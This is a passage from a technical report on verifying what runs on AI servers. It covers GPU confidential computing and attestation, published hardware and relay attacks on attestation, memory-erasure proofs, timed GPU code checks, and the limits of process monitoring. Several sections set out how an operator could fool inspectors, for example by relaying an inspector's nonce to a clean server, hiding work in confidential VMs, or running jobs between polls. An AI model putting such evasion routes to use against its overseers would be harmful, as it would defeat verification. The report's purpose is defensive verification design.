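6. A key service, following the verifier's decision, releases the key that decrypts the model's weights.

The verifier needs reports from both the processor and the GPU, because the processor's report does not establish that the GPU is genuine and the GPU's report does not identify the software using it.

Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation checks succeed, whereas Gu and colleagues place the key negotiation earlier, while the driver is starting. A developer doesn't need to resolve this difference, because it can withhold the key to the weights until it has checked both reports itself.

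| Where the data is | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell (B200) |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory of the confidential virtual machine | Encrypted by the processor | Encrypted by the processor |
| Link between processor and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| NVLink, the connection between GPUs | Untested: the H100 host supported one GPU per confidential virtual machine | Encrypted |
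| The GPU's own memory | Plaintext | Probably plaintext |

On the last row, Gu and colleagues write that code and data must be in plaintext in GPU memory while the GPU works on them. A barrier against outside access protects them, as does the difficulty of probing memory inside the chip's package. Asad and Grunseid claim in their introduction that weights stay encrypted in GPU memory too, but their list of what Blackwell encrypts does not include GPU memory. A verifier should not rely on that claim without better evidence.

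### What the protection costs

Operators will not use confidential computing if it halves the speed of their models. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) measured the slowdown in *Confidential LLM Inference*. They ran Llama 2 models on Intel processors with TDX and with SGX, an older Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. They also tested H100 GPUs. Asad and Grunseid tested eight B200 GPUs with TDX, comparing runs on the same machine with the protection on and off.

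| Study | Setup | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | Llama 2, one 32-core Xeon processor, SGX | 4.8–6.2% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | The same, TDX | 5.5–10.7% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Two processors, TDX | 12.1–23.8% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 GPUs | 4–8%, less with larger batches and inputs |
| Asad and Grunseid | Serving a 229-billion-parameter model on four B200s | About 1.5% |
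| Asad and Grunseid | The same model on eight B200s | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Serving on one B200 with unmodified software | 35–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight B200s | 10–13% |

Part of the overhead measured for TDX comes from using a virtual machine. TDX added 3.0–7.0% compared with an ordinary virtual machine on the same processor.

Asad and Grunseid attribute the high figure for unmodified software largely to GPU commands, each of which took about 12 microseconds longer with the protection on. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, each step took 2.4 times as long. Bundling the commands into one cut the penalty to 4%, but the explanation looks incomplete, because the command delays account for only about 2.2 of the 3.7 milliseconds added to each step. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing, and they did not test whether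 the protection holds or how long attestation takes. Their paired runs still make the figures fairly credible for a well-tuned system.

Confidential mode also makes the node harder to monitor. It turns off NVIDIA's tools for tracing GPU work and restricts the GPU's fine-grained timers, because both could leak protected data. A verifier accounting for GPU memory would also have to explain the roughly 700 MB that the driver reserves on each B200.

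### What a TEE leaves open

A working TEE keeps other tenants on the node from reading or altering the protected tenant, but it does not show that there are no other tenants.

Suppose again that a cloud provider splits the example server between two customers, and that the first customer now uses a confidential virtual machine with its GPUs in confidential mode. The second customer is still training a model on the other half. Every signature and measurement in the first customer's reports is correct, but the reports would look the same if the second customer left, because they cover only the first customer's virtual machine and its attached GPUs and don't list what else is on the node.

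The TEE may be enough for a customer who fears theft of the weights, but it does not support the clean node claim. It supports only part of the full isolation claim, because the host can still slow or stop the guest and tenants can still affect each other's timing through shared hardware.

A TEE can make an inspector's job harder, because an operator could hide undeclared work inside a confidential virtual machine. The host can list the virtual machine but not the programs inside it, as is also the case with AWS's confidential sandboxes. The inspector should require every confidential virtual machine on the node to attest to the inspector directly, and treat any that does not as unauthorised.

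The launch measurement covers the guest only at the moment it starts. If an administrator logs in an hour later and runs a program that copies users' messages, the measurement does not change. IMA can record the new program in a TDX register or a virtual TPM, provided that the guest's kernel has not been compromised. Building the guest from a minimal, read-only system also leaves few programs that can be started later. Neither measure stops an attacker from exploiting a flaw in the model-serving software to run code inside a process already on the allowlist, and detecting this requires monitoring after launch.

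### How the evidence can fail

The signatures on these systems' attestation reports trace back to a key held by Intel, AMD or NVIDIA. Anyone who controlled such a key could certify a chip that does not exist, and a dishonest manufacturer could ship firmware that signs false reports. An outside verifier has almost no way to rule out either possibility, particularly for GPUs, where most of the relevant code is secret. For example, NVIDIA's patents and conference talk name different internal GPU processors as the one that performs attestation. This discrepancy shows how little an outsider can check, though Gu and colleagues argue that it makes no difference to security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. Attestation by timed challenge, which this report groups with the memory checks, is meant to work without manufacturers' keys.

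Honest manufacturers also make mistakes. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) describes a flaw that let a malicious host change the behaviour of a program inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD rated it medium severity and had released most of the fixes in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports a more damaging flaw, which ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026. It let a malicious host read and write protected memory and forge attestation reports without physical access, and the attack succeeded every time in the researchers' tests. AMD issued firmware updates for this flaw as well. A verifier should reject reports from processors with older firmware, so it must follow security notices for as long as it relies on attestation.

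Manufacturers do not promise to fix attacks that need physical access to the server. Researchers published four such attacks between September 2025 and September 2026. DDR4 and DDR5 in the table are successive generations of server memory.

| Attack | Guarantee that failed | Memory | Manufacturers' position |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Secrecy of the key that signs SGX reports | DDR4 | Intel: out of scope |
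| Battering RAM (2025) | Protection of memory from someone with physical access | DDR4 | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Secrecy of attestation keys, including those for TDX | DDR5 | Intel and AMD: no fix planned |
| DDRop (2026) | Assurance that the processor reads current data instead of old data | DDR5 | Intel and AMD: outside their threat models |

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, says the WireTap attack needed less than $1,000 of hardware and under 45 minutes to obtain a signing key. An attacker with such a key can produce valid reports for software running outside a TEE.

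Intel (2025) noted that WireTap and Battering RAM were specific to its third-generation Xeon platforms with DDR4, but within weeks TEE.fail showed that newer systems were also vulnerable. SecurityWeek quotes the discoverers of TEE.fail as saying that it also breaks NVIDIA's GPU attestation, which relies on the confidential virtual machine. Intel replied that its position on physical attacks had not changed, and SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned mitigations.

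*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that requires $159 of parts and one brief visit to the server, after which the attacker can do everything in software. On Intel's TDX, the researchers gave their own virtual machine the launch measurement of a trusted one, so it passed remote attestation. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the attack has a more limited effect on AMD's technology and that a simple software patch cannot fix the problem.

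Whether the manufacturers' position is reasonable depends on who the verifier is. A tenant of a large cloud provider can probably accept it if the provider guards its buildings well, though a dishonest technician would still be a risk. A developer whose model runs at a customer's site cannot accept it, and neither can an inspector who distrusts the operator. Their attestation reports would come from a machine in the suspect's building, which makes them weak evidence unless something else protects the hardware, such as the tamper-proof enclosure that Petrie and colleagues propose.

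### Evidence from another machine

Attestation can also fail when genuine evidence comes from the wrong machine. Clients usually reach a confidential virtual machine through TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. In *attested TLS*, the server also sends attestation evidence, and the client needs to know that this evidence describes the machine at the other end of the connection.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses Intel's version of attested TLS and a proposed internet standard. Both replace the ordinary certificate, which identifies the server, with attestation evidence, which identifies the software. An attacker can therefore *divert* a connection to any server in the world that runs the same software in a TEE, including one whose TEE the attacker has broken.

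The vulnerability CVE-2026-33697 allows a related but separate attack called a *relay*, in which the attacker passes the client's request to a genuine machine and presents that machine's evidence as its own. The primary paper is *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* by Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026). Press coverage, including SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, has described diversion and relay as if they were one attack.

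The relay analysis rests on a condition that a safe protocol should always meet. Let $e$ be a piece of evidence, $x$ the secret that the client links to it, and $y$ the secret that the attested server links to it. Then

$$\text{Client}(e, x) \wedge \text{Server}(e, y) \Rightarrow x = y.$$

If $x$ and $y$ differ, the client has accepted one machine's evidence while sharing its secret with another. The condition can apply to any of three secrets that arise in turn as a connection is set up. The last matters most because it encrypts the client's data. The researchers used ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on protocols, to test seven ways of tying evidence to a connection during set-up, and found that all seven allowed relays. They think attestation during set-up can at best protect the second secret, because the server has not yet proved its identity when it sends the evidence.

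How serious this is depends on what the attacker already has. NIST's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the official record, covers versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a confidential computing system, and states that the attacker must first extract the connection's temporary private key from the server, through physical access or a hardware flaw. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues that the fault is in how the protocol was put together and that attestation itself still works. Anjuna sells confidential computing products, but the distinction is fair. The researchers answer that remote attestation is supposed to protect against an attacker who controls the server, so a design that fails when such an attacker gets one temporary key provides little extra protection.

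Ordinary review can miss the flaw. Sardar (2026) writes in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, a message to the standards body's TLS group, that the security firm Trail of Bits had assessed Meta's AI system thoroughly without finding the flaw. That assessment did not use formal methods such as ProVerif.

The proposed remedy is to attest after the connection is established and tie the evidence to a value that only the two ends of the connection can compute. Sardar's guidelines report no known attacks on this method but no finished proof. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists the responses up to September 2026. Supporters of the original proposed standard withdrew it in July, and the vendor Privasys moved two products to the later method in September. Sardar and colleagues believe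 that systems from Meta and Edgeless Systems are still vulnerable. Their paper is an unfinished draft that argues for one side, though it cites vendors' own security notices for much of this account.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different fix called TLSLatch. It attests the origin of the server's temporary key material for the connection and holds back the client's outgoing traffic until that check succeeds. Existing applications and certificates need no changes.

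An operator could deceive an inspector by relaying the inspector's challenge to another server. Suppose server A is clean and server B runs the model alongside an undeclared program. The inspector connects to B, B passes the nonce to A, and A returns a valid quote, so the inspector approves B based on A's evidence. A fresh nonce does not prevent this, because A signs the nonce that B forwards. The inspector should require the evidence to include the chip's unique identifier and check that identifier against a hardware inventory, which also defends against diversion. The operator could still give B's address as A's, so the inspector should also tie the evidence to the connection.

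### TEEs in AI governance

The best argument for TEEs is that they let two parties who distrust each other share a machine. A developer can run its weights on someone else's servers, and an inspector can learn which software handled them without seeing the weights. The known alternatives are much slower. Chrapek and colleagues note that computing directly on encrypted data can take up to 10,000 times as long, which is too slow for large models, while a TEE slows the work by a few per cent. TEE hardware is also already on sale, unlike most of the special chips researchers have proposed for verifying AI agreements.

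There are serious objections to relying on attestation. It depends on keys held by a few companies, and states in an international agreement may not trust a foreign manufacturer, or may suspect that its government can dictate what it signs. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security told The Register that confidential computing "alone cannot satisfy the requirements for digital sovereignty", in a statement quoted by Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues. Weak protection against physical access is a bigger problem in governance than in ordinary cloud computing, because the suspected party often owns the building. Attestation also shows only what a chosen guest loaded, while an inspector usually wants to know what else is running.

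TEEs seem well suited to protecting a developer's weights from a cloud provider that has a reputation to lose. They provide much less convincing evidence when the operator can open its own servers. The WireTap paper reaches a similar conclusion about networks that let anyone contribute a machine, and recommends requiring further permission instead of trusting arbitrary participants based on attestation. In an inspection, the equivalent would be guards, seals or cameras that the operator does not control, installed before the first quote and kept in place for as long as the inspector relies on the results.

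## Proving that memory holds nothing else

Measured boot and attestation give a verifier a record of what a machine loaded, but they do not show that the rest of its memory is empty. The verifier also has to trust keys that a chip manufacturer installed. In a *proof of secure erasure* (PoSE), the verifier instead makes the machine fill its entire memory with data the verifier can predict, then checks that the data is there. A machine that passes has no room left for another program, even a hidden one.

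The verifier does not have to trust any software on the machine, because a compromised kernel can leave a process off its list but cannot return data it has discarded. The trusted computing base is the verifier's own computer, its clock and its connection to the machine. The verifier also has to know how much memory the machine has and how fast it can compute.

### Filling memory and checking it

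Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed the first protocol of this kind in 2010, for small devices such as sensors. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) describes how it works. The verifier sends a random value as large as the device's memory, and the device returns a keyed checksum of it. The key is the last part of the value to arrive, so the device has to store everything before it can compute the checksum. This leaves no room for malware, but a forensic laboratory might still be able to recover the old data.

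Later protocols ask for pieces of the stored data itself. In the simplest one from Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, the verifier sends the random data, asks for a block at random and times the answer, then repeats this for many rounds. A machine that secretly keeps a fraction $f$ of its memory for something else will lack the right block about that often. Its chance of passing $r$ rounds is therefore roughly

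$$(1-f)^r.$$

In an example Bursuc and colleagues give for one of their protocols, a 6 KB malicious program on a device with 100 KB of memory has about a one in a thousand chance of escaping detection after 112 rounds. A program that occupies a smaller share of memory takes more rounds to catch. For 100 MB hidden in the example server's 2 TB of system memory, the same confidence requires about 138,000 rounds, which would take less than two and a half minutes at a millisecond each.

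Sending the fill over a network can be slow. samdorey's *Memory Wipes*, which reports on tests by the engineering company Amodo Design, estimates that sending 500 TB, enough to fill a whole rack, would take two to three hours over a 400-gigabit link. The same link could fill the example server's 3.4 TB or so of system and GPU memory in about 70 seconds, so streaming looks attractive for a single node if the operator allows the verifier such a fast connection. Amodo, which wants to wipe whole clusters, chose to send a short random *seed* from which the machine calculates the fill itself.

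### Labels that are slow to rebuild

When the fill is generated from a short seed, the machine could discard part of it, use the freed memory for something else, and recalculate whatever the verifier asks for. The fill therefore has to be slow to rebuild piece by piece, but quick enough to generate in full on a machine that follows the protocol.

The solution is a graph, a set of points called *nodes* joined by one-way arrows that never loop back. Each node has a *label*, which is a hash of the node's number and the labels of its *parents*, the nodes with arrows into it:

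$$L(n) = H(n \,\|\, L(p_1) \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, L(p_k))$$

The seed determines the hash function $H$, and the machine fills its memory with the labels. Nobody can calculate a label without first having its parents' labels.

A simple chain, in which each node has one parent, would not be enough. A cheat could keep every thousandth label in a chain of a million, freeing 99.9% of the memory, and rebuild any other label with at most 999 hashes. This would take at most about 24 microseconds at the 40.9 million hashes a second that Amodo measured on a server processor.

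Bursuc and colleagues designed a graph with so many crossing paths that this shortcut fails. Suppose the machine should store $m$ labels but keeps only $k$, chosen from anywhere in the graph. Then at least $m-k$ of the labels it should have stored lie at the end of a path of at least $\gamma$ missing labels. Rebuilding any one of them takes at least $\gamma$ hashes. Extra processor cores cannot compute these hashes in parallel, because each needs the result of the one before.

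Let $q$ be the number of hashes that the machine can do in one round trip, between the moment the verifier sends a challenge and the deadline for the answer. The proof is secure if

$$q < \gamma.$$

Some labels in the graph are much easier to rebuild than others. The first takes a single hash, so a cheat could delete it and recompute it with almost no work. The verifier therefore counts and challenges only the *robust* labels, for which the guarantee holds. The machine calculates the others as intermediate values and then overwrites them. It can do nearly all of this in the space that the robust labels will end up occupying, which matters because the proof does not cover any extra working space.

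### Amodo's figures for AI hardware

Amodo tested a server with a 32-core AMD processor and NVIDIA H200 GPUs. It assumed a round trip of 1 millisecond, during which the processor can do

$$q = 40{,}900{,}000 \times 0.001 = 40{,}900$$

hashes. In this design $\gamma$ has to be a power of two, so Amodo used 65,536, the first one above $q$. Rebuilding a missing label would then take at least 1.6 milliseconds and miss the deadline. An operator who secretly fitted a processor with more than 1.6 times the hashing speed could beat this setting, although the verifier could restore the margin with a shorter deadline or a larger $\gamma$.

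Most of the work is calculating intermediate labels that the machine does not keep. A region of 130 GiB holds about 4.4 billion labels of 32 bytes each. If a single graph covers the region, the machine has to calculate 9.1 trillion labels, or 2,084 for every one it keeps. At the measured speed, this takes a little over 61 hours.

A graph that size makes cheating much harder than necessary, since rebuilding a label only has to take longer than the round trip. Amodo therefore splits the memory into chunks of 65,536 robust labels, or 2 MiB, and gives each chunk its own graph. Bursuc and colleagues prove that separate graphs with the same $\gamma$ keep their guarantee when combined, so the split doesn't help the machine cheat as long as $q$ stays below $\gamma$.

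Smaller graphs need fewer hashes per label. Bursuc and colleagues count about $2(k^2+k+3)$ hashes per robust label in a graph with $2^k$ robust labels. This gives roughly 2,100 for a graph covering the whole region ($k=32$) and 550 for one chunk ($k=16$), so using chunks would by itself cut the 61 hours to about 16. The machine can also fill many chunks in parallel, and Amodo used 32 processor threads.

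The GPUs fill their own memory. Amodo uses one hash function for GPU memory, which runs best on GPUs, and another for system memory and drives, which runs best on the main processor. This makes it harder to cheat by using one kind of chip to do the other's work.

Amodo then estimated times for a tray of NVIDIA's GB200 system, a larger machine that it had not wiped.

| Figure | Where it comes from |
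|---|---|
| 40.9 million hashes a second | Measured on the test server's processor |
| Round trip of 1 ms | Assumed, as a safe overestimate |
| 61 hours for 130 GiB in one graph | Calculated from the measured hash rate |
| 43 minutes for a GB200 tray without drives | Scaled up from tests on the H200 server |
| About 1 hour 35 minutes for a 1 TB drive | Measured on one drive |
| Over 24 hours for a GB200 tray with 15 TB of drives | Scaled up from that one drive |

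The 43-minute figure replaces an earlier one that Amodo withdrew because the calculation left out part of the requirement to use only robust labels. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a 2026 working draft on verifying AI agreements, also gives an estimate of tens of minutes for a group of servers without drives. That estimate is probably not independent support, because another edition of the draft, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, cites Amodo's first test.

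The estimate for drives is the less certain of the two. The test drive was advertised as writing 4,000 MB a second, but it slowed to 70 to 180 MiB a second after about 12 GiB. Newer drives probably slow down less, and a machine might be able to fill several at once. Calculating labels fast enough could then become the bottleneck, and samdorey suggests using the GPUs for that.

Amodo has not yet published timings for the challenges. The slow part is the verifier's work, because the verifier has to calculate the graph of every chunk it challenges. If it issued 138,000 random challenges across the example server's 2 TB of system memory, it would have to calculate the graphs of roughly one chunk in seven. It can do this before or while the machine fills its memory.

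The simple formula for the chance of passing assumes that the attacker never guesses, so every hash it computes is a real step in the graph and every answer it sends is correct. Bursuc and colleagues prove a weaker bound for attackers who may guess. With 2 TB of memory, 32-byte labels and Amodo's value of $q$, that bound gives assurance only if the attacker is hiding more than about a fifth of the memory. They consider the no-guessing assumption plausible and leave closing the gap between the two bounds to future work. Until that is done, a verifier looking for a 100 MB program must assume that the attacker never guesses.

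### What a wipe leaves out

The wiping program itself needs some memory. On an ordinary system, the kernel also interferes with the wipe, because it decides where data is physically stored, may move it to a drive, and can stop a program that uses too much memory. In a trial on a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer, Amodo built the wiping program into a stripped-down kernel and loaded it over the network. The program wiped more than 1,900 MB of the computer's 2 GB of memory and all of an attached drive.

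For AI servers, which also need GPU drivers, Amodo expects to leave less than 1 GiB unwiped. That is a tiny share of the machine's memory, but it could hold the 100 MB program ten times over. The verifier needs other evidence about this remainder, such as a measurement of the wiping system as it boots. A wipe also excludes hidden programs only from memory that the verifier knows about and can challenge. Network cards, management controllers and switches have their own memory, and drives contain spare storage that the operating system cannot address. An operator could also install undeclared memory.

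The machine also has to hold the entire fill at once. If a verifier wiped one drive and then the next, the operator could move a hidden program to the second drive during the first wipe, and back during the second. The operator could do the same between neighbouring servers if the verifier cannot watch their connections. The verifier should fill everything before issuing the first challenge, and mix challenges to memory and drives so that the operator cannot predict which comes next.

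Even a perfect wipe shows only what memory held at the moment of the challenges. Afterwards the operator has to reload the operating system, the drivers and the model, and could load an undeclared program with them. The wipe gives the verifier a known starting point, so it is most useful if the verifier also controls or records what enters the machine next. For this reason, proposals for AI agreements combine wipes with monitoring network traffic and re-running declared work.

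The machine time lost to frequent wipes would be significant but perhaps tolerable. A 43-minute wipe every day would take up about 3% of a machine's time, not counting the challenges and reloading. A 24-hour wipe that included the drives would take up about the same share if the verifier required it once a month.

Routine clearing of memory takes much less work but proves less. Gu and colleagues found that in NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, the driver overwrites GPU memory when freeing it, using signed commands that the host cannot alter. This helps keep one tenant's leftover data from the next tenant, but it gives an outside verifier no evidence that the overwriting took place, so the verifier has to trust NVIDIA's software.

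### Help from another machine

A dishonest machine could pass any of these tests by storing the fill on another computer and fetching pieces as needed. Most early designs assumed that the machine was isolated during the test. Isolating a small wireless device meant jamming nearby radios or putting the device in a metal cage.

Trujillo-Rasua (2019), in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers*, objects to jamming because attackers can get around it and it may be illegal on some frequencies. Instead of requiring isolation, the paper assumes a *distant attacker*, who can read, block and change any message but must stay at least a set distance from the verifier. Under the paper's assumptions, no protocol can resist an attacker who is allowed to be at zero distance. Bursuc and colleagues, including Trujillo-Rasua, later noticed that an attacker could defeat the paper's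 proposed protocol by adapting to earlier challenges.

Bursuc and colleagues' protocols enforce the distance between the machine and any outside helper by timing every round. The helper may have unlimited computing power and may even rewrite the machine's memory between rounds, but it cannot help between a challenge and its answer, because a message to the helper and back would miss the deadline. The machine has to answer from what it holds at that moment. For three such protocols, they prove limits on the attacker's chance of success, and they describe these protocols as the first with proofs that do not assume isolation.

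Ruling out help from other machines is hard in a data centre. A round trip of 1 millisecond is a cautious assumption for calculating how many hashes a cheat could do, but it is far too long for a response deadline. A signal in optical fibre can travel about 100 km and back in that time, and a server in the next rack can respond within microseconds. The verifier could set a deadline of a few microseconds, disconnect the machine from its neighbours, or wipe every machine close enough to help. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* also requires the verifier to rule out memory access from other machines, by response time or disconnection, and adds that timing precise enough to tell servers apart could require an expensive probe in each one.

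The verifier must also know which machine is answering. These protocols use no secret keys, so Bursuc and colleagues suggest a separate check, such as looking at the device. In a data centre, an inspector could trace the cable from the verifier's equipment to the server.

Most published tests used tiny devices. Gil-Pons and colleagues ran seven protocols on three microcontrollers, the largest of which had 440 KB of memory. All seven were feasible, though they took several seconds on slow devices, and none was best in every setting. Bursuc and colleagues' prototype took a quarter of a second to simulate erasing 32 KB on a desktop computer, but it did not test the timed rounds. The example server has nearly eight million times as much memory as the largest microcontroller. Amodo's experiments are much closer to the server's scale, but they do not yet show that a verifier could exclude outside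 help on an AI server, because there are no results for the challenge phase.

### Timing the code on a GPU

*Software-based attestation* also uses timed challenges, but it checks what code is running without emptying the memory first. Researchers built such systems for ordinary processors before *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to NVIDIA's A100 GPU.

A verifier program on the host sends the GPU a small checking program and a set of random challenges. The checking program uses the challenges to calculate a checksum of its own code, keeping all 108 of the GPU's processing units busy. The verifier calculates the same checksum and times the GPU's response. Altered code should make the response wrong or late, and any other program computing on the GPU should slow the checksum down. If the response is correct and on time, the checking program hashes the intended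 workload, establishes an encryption key with the verifier and starts the workload directly, which leaves no gap for other code to run.

The timing can be very precise. In Ivanov and colleagues' best version, the checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds. They set the deadline at 0.4964 seconds and expect an honest GPU to miss it about once in 200 attempts. When they added a single no-op instruction to the program's loop, the fastest time rose to 0.4966 seconds, just past the deadline.

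That version left out an important protection that ties the checksum to the running code. With it on, the GPU reached only 75% of its peak speed, so an attacker would have spare capacity. A longer checksum brought the GPU back to full speed, but the verifier then needed between 8 and 39 minutes to calculate the expected answer, depending on its processor. Ivanov and colleagues think NVIDIA could solve this with a small change to the hardware. Until someone does, the precise timing result does not apply to the full design.

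To set the deadline, the verifier also has to know the GPU's exact model, number of cores, memory design and clock speed, because a faster chip would leave time for undeclared work. If a server contains several kinds of GPU, the verifier should start with the fastest and keep it occupied while checking the rest. An operator checking its own server can look up the hardware details, but an inspector would have to confirm them without relying on the operator.

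The checking program has to be as fast as the chip allows, or an attacker could write a faster one and use the time saved. NVIDIA publishes little about the A100's native instructions, so Ivanov and colleagues had to work out their format and write the critical part of the program by hand. They would probably have to repeat much of this work for each new generation of GPU.

SAGE needs no secret key inside the GPU, but its verifier runs in an SGX enclave on the host. A remote party therefore still relies on Intel's attestation, whose keys WireTap exposed on some systems. The prototype's security also depends on NVIDIA's driver and supporting software, which run outside the enclave.

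Here too, another machine could help compute the checksum. The deadline allows about 2.3 milliseconds beyond the average time, which is more than enough to reach a faster GPU elsewhere in the data centre. Ivanov and colleagues propose shortening the checksum until this allowance is smaller than the network delay.

The checksum covers 524,288 bytes, while an A100 has at least 40 GB of memory, so an idle program's data could sit in the rest even if the check succeeds. The verifier also has to repeat the check before each new workload, because the assurance ends when the previous one finishes. In Ivanov and colleagues' larger benchmark, the check took about 3.5 times as long as the matrix multiplication that followed it. A model server usually runs many short GPU programs, so its operator would have to combine them into one long-running program or spend most of the GPU's time on checks.

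## Listing the running processes

Wiping a node's memory or timing its code interrupts the model, so an operator can do either only occasionally. Between those checks, the easiest evidence to collect is a list of the processes running on the node, which the verifier can compare with the allowlist. An ordinary list takes about a second to produce, but it can leave out processes for several reasons, some of them innocent.

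### Where the tools get their information

On Linux, `ps` and similar tools read `/proc`, a directory that has one numbered folder for each process. When a program opens a file in `/proc`, the kernel generates the contents from its own records instead of reading them from a drive. Each folder gives the process's name, arguments, parent, user and control group, which covers much of an allowlist entry. It also has a link to the program file, from which the verifier can compute the hash. An administrator can configure `/proc` to hide other users' processes from ordinary accounts, so the verifier needs administrator rights.

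NVIDIA's command-line tool `nvidia-smi` gets its list of processes from the GPU driver, through a library called NVML. The driver runs inside the kernel and records which processes have opened a session on each GPU. The tool shows each process's number, name and GPU memory use. A program that copies users' messages without using a GPU will not appear in the list.

The tool also shows the total memory in use on each GPU, which the verifier can compare with the memory used by the listed processes. If a GPU has 151.2 GB in use and its only listed process accounts for 150.4 GB, the driver may have reserved the other 0.8 GB, or a process that the tool failed to list may be using it. An operator who has measured the driver's reservation on an idle GPU can tell which is more likely.

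Both tools list fewer processes when run inside a container, because Linux normally gives each container its own *process namespace*, a separate set of process numbers. The model server might be process 1 in its container and process 4120 on the host. A program in the container can list the processes in its own namespace, but not those on the host or in other containers. Inside a container, `nvidia-smi` often shows GPU memory in use but no process using it, because the driver records host process numbers, which have no meaning in the container.

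The verifier should therefore run both tools on the host, or in a container with access to the host's namespace, as many monitoring agents do. The host's list still omits processes inside virtual machines, and the host's `nvidia-smi` cannot report on a GPU that a virtual machine has taken over.

### Polling

`ps` and `nvidia-smi` show what is running at one moment. To watch a node over time, an operator can run them repeatedly or install an agent such as osquery, an open-source program that presents a machine's state as database tables. The operator can schedule osquery to query the process table every 60 seconds and log what changed since the previous result.

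A program that stays in memory will appear at the next poll, but a short-lived one may start and finish between polls. If a process lives for $L$ seconds, starts at a random moment, and the agent polls every $T$ seconds, the chance of catching it is

$$P = \min\left(1, \frac{L}{T}\right).$$

With $L = 2$ and $T = 60$, this gives 2/60, or about 3%. A ten-second job has a chance of about 17%.

The verifier is more likely to catch a process that runs repeatedly. If the two-second process runs once an hour, the chance of catching it at least once in a day is $1-(29/30)^{24}$, or about 56%. It would have to run 89 times before the chance reached 95%. These figures assume that the timing is random, but scheduled jobs usually start on the minute. If the agent polls at 30 seconds past every minute, it will never catch a two-second job that starts on the minute. Polling at a random moment within each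 minute solves this. Polling every two seconds would catch the process every time, but would take 30 times as many polls.

### Recording processes as they start

An event recorder records each process as it starts, so in principle it catches even the most short-lived ones. Linux has had a built-in recorder, Linux Audit, for about two decades. *Ellipsis* (2022) describes how it works. When a program makes a *system call*, a request to the kernel, the kernel compares the call with the administrator's rules. If a rule matches, the kernel puts a record in a buffer and lets the program continue. Separate daemons, including auditd, later move the records to storage. If calls arrive faster than the daemons can empty the buffer, it overflows and some records are lost.

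Another kernel tracing system, ftrace, has a similar weakness. According to *WOOTdroid* (2026), new events silently overwrite older ones if the program reading them falls behind. Linux Audit at least counts the records it drops, so a verifier should ask for that count along with the log.

Newer recorders use eBPF programs. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) explains that these programs can run when a kernel function starts and finishes, and can access all its arguments. The security tools Falco, Tetragon and Tracee are built on eBPF and can select events inside the kernel or raise an alert when activity matches a rule. Tetragon and Tracee can also identify the Kubernetes pod behind an event, which makes it easier to compare the event with an allowlist. Linux Audit, which predates containers, doesn't record which container a process belongs to.

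Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, measured the overhead of telemetry systems and how many events they lost. One test started a tiny program 50,000 times in a row, and others served network requests or wrote files. The researchers knew how many events each test should produce, so they could calculate the share that each system lost.

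| Method | What it covers | Extra processor time | Events lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ps` or osquery every minute | Processes running at each poll | Not tested, usually small | Any process that lives and dies between polls |
| SPADE, which uses auditd | Selected system calls | 13.4% when starting programs | 91–99% |
| One eBPF program on a security hook | New processes only | 1.13% | Not reported |
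| eAudit, which uses eBPF | 81 system calls | 5.9% for network requests, 12% for files | None |

Auditd may not be the only cause of SPADE's heavy losses. SPADE also builds a graph of how files and processes relate, and the three eBPF or kernel-based systems that build such graphs lost most of their events in most tests too. eAudit instead writes out a plain stream of events. Houssel and colleagues tested Sysdig, Tracee and Tetragon, and report considerable losses when such tools monitor many system calls. A model server starts few new programs once it is running, so an operator who records only process starts should lose far fewer events than in these stress tests. The operator can check by starting a known number of short-lived programs and counting the records.

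An event recorder can also record the wrong details. Many system calls refer to data that the calling program can still change, so a recorder may log a different file name from the one the kernel opens. Houssel and colleagues count 282 of the 407 system calls in Linux 6.14 as vulnerable, including 30 of the 41 that appear in Falco's attack signatures. eBPF programs attached to the kernel's *security hooks*, the points where it decides whether to allow an action, are much less vulnerable because the kernel has already made its own copy of the data. These hooks also added less overhead than the alternatives when the recorder had to log whether the kernel allowed the action.

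Attaching the recorder to a single container reduces the overhead further, to 0.45% in the test that started programs, compared with 1.66% for recording every event and filtering afterwards. Houssel and colleagues recommend single-container recording for production systems, but the recorder has to cover the whole host to support the isolation claim, because an undeclared program will probably run outside the container that holds the model.

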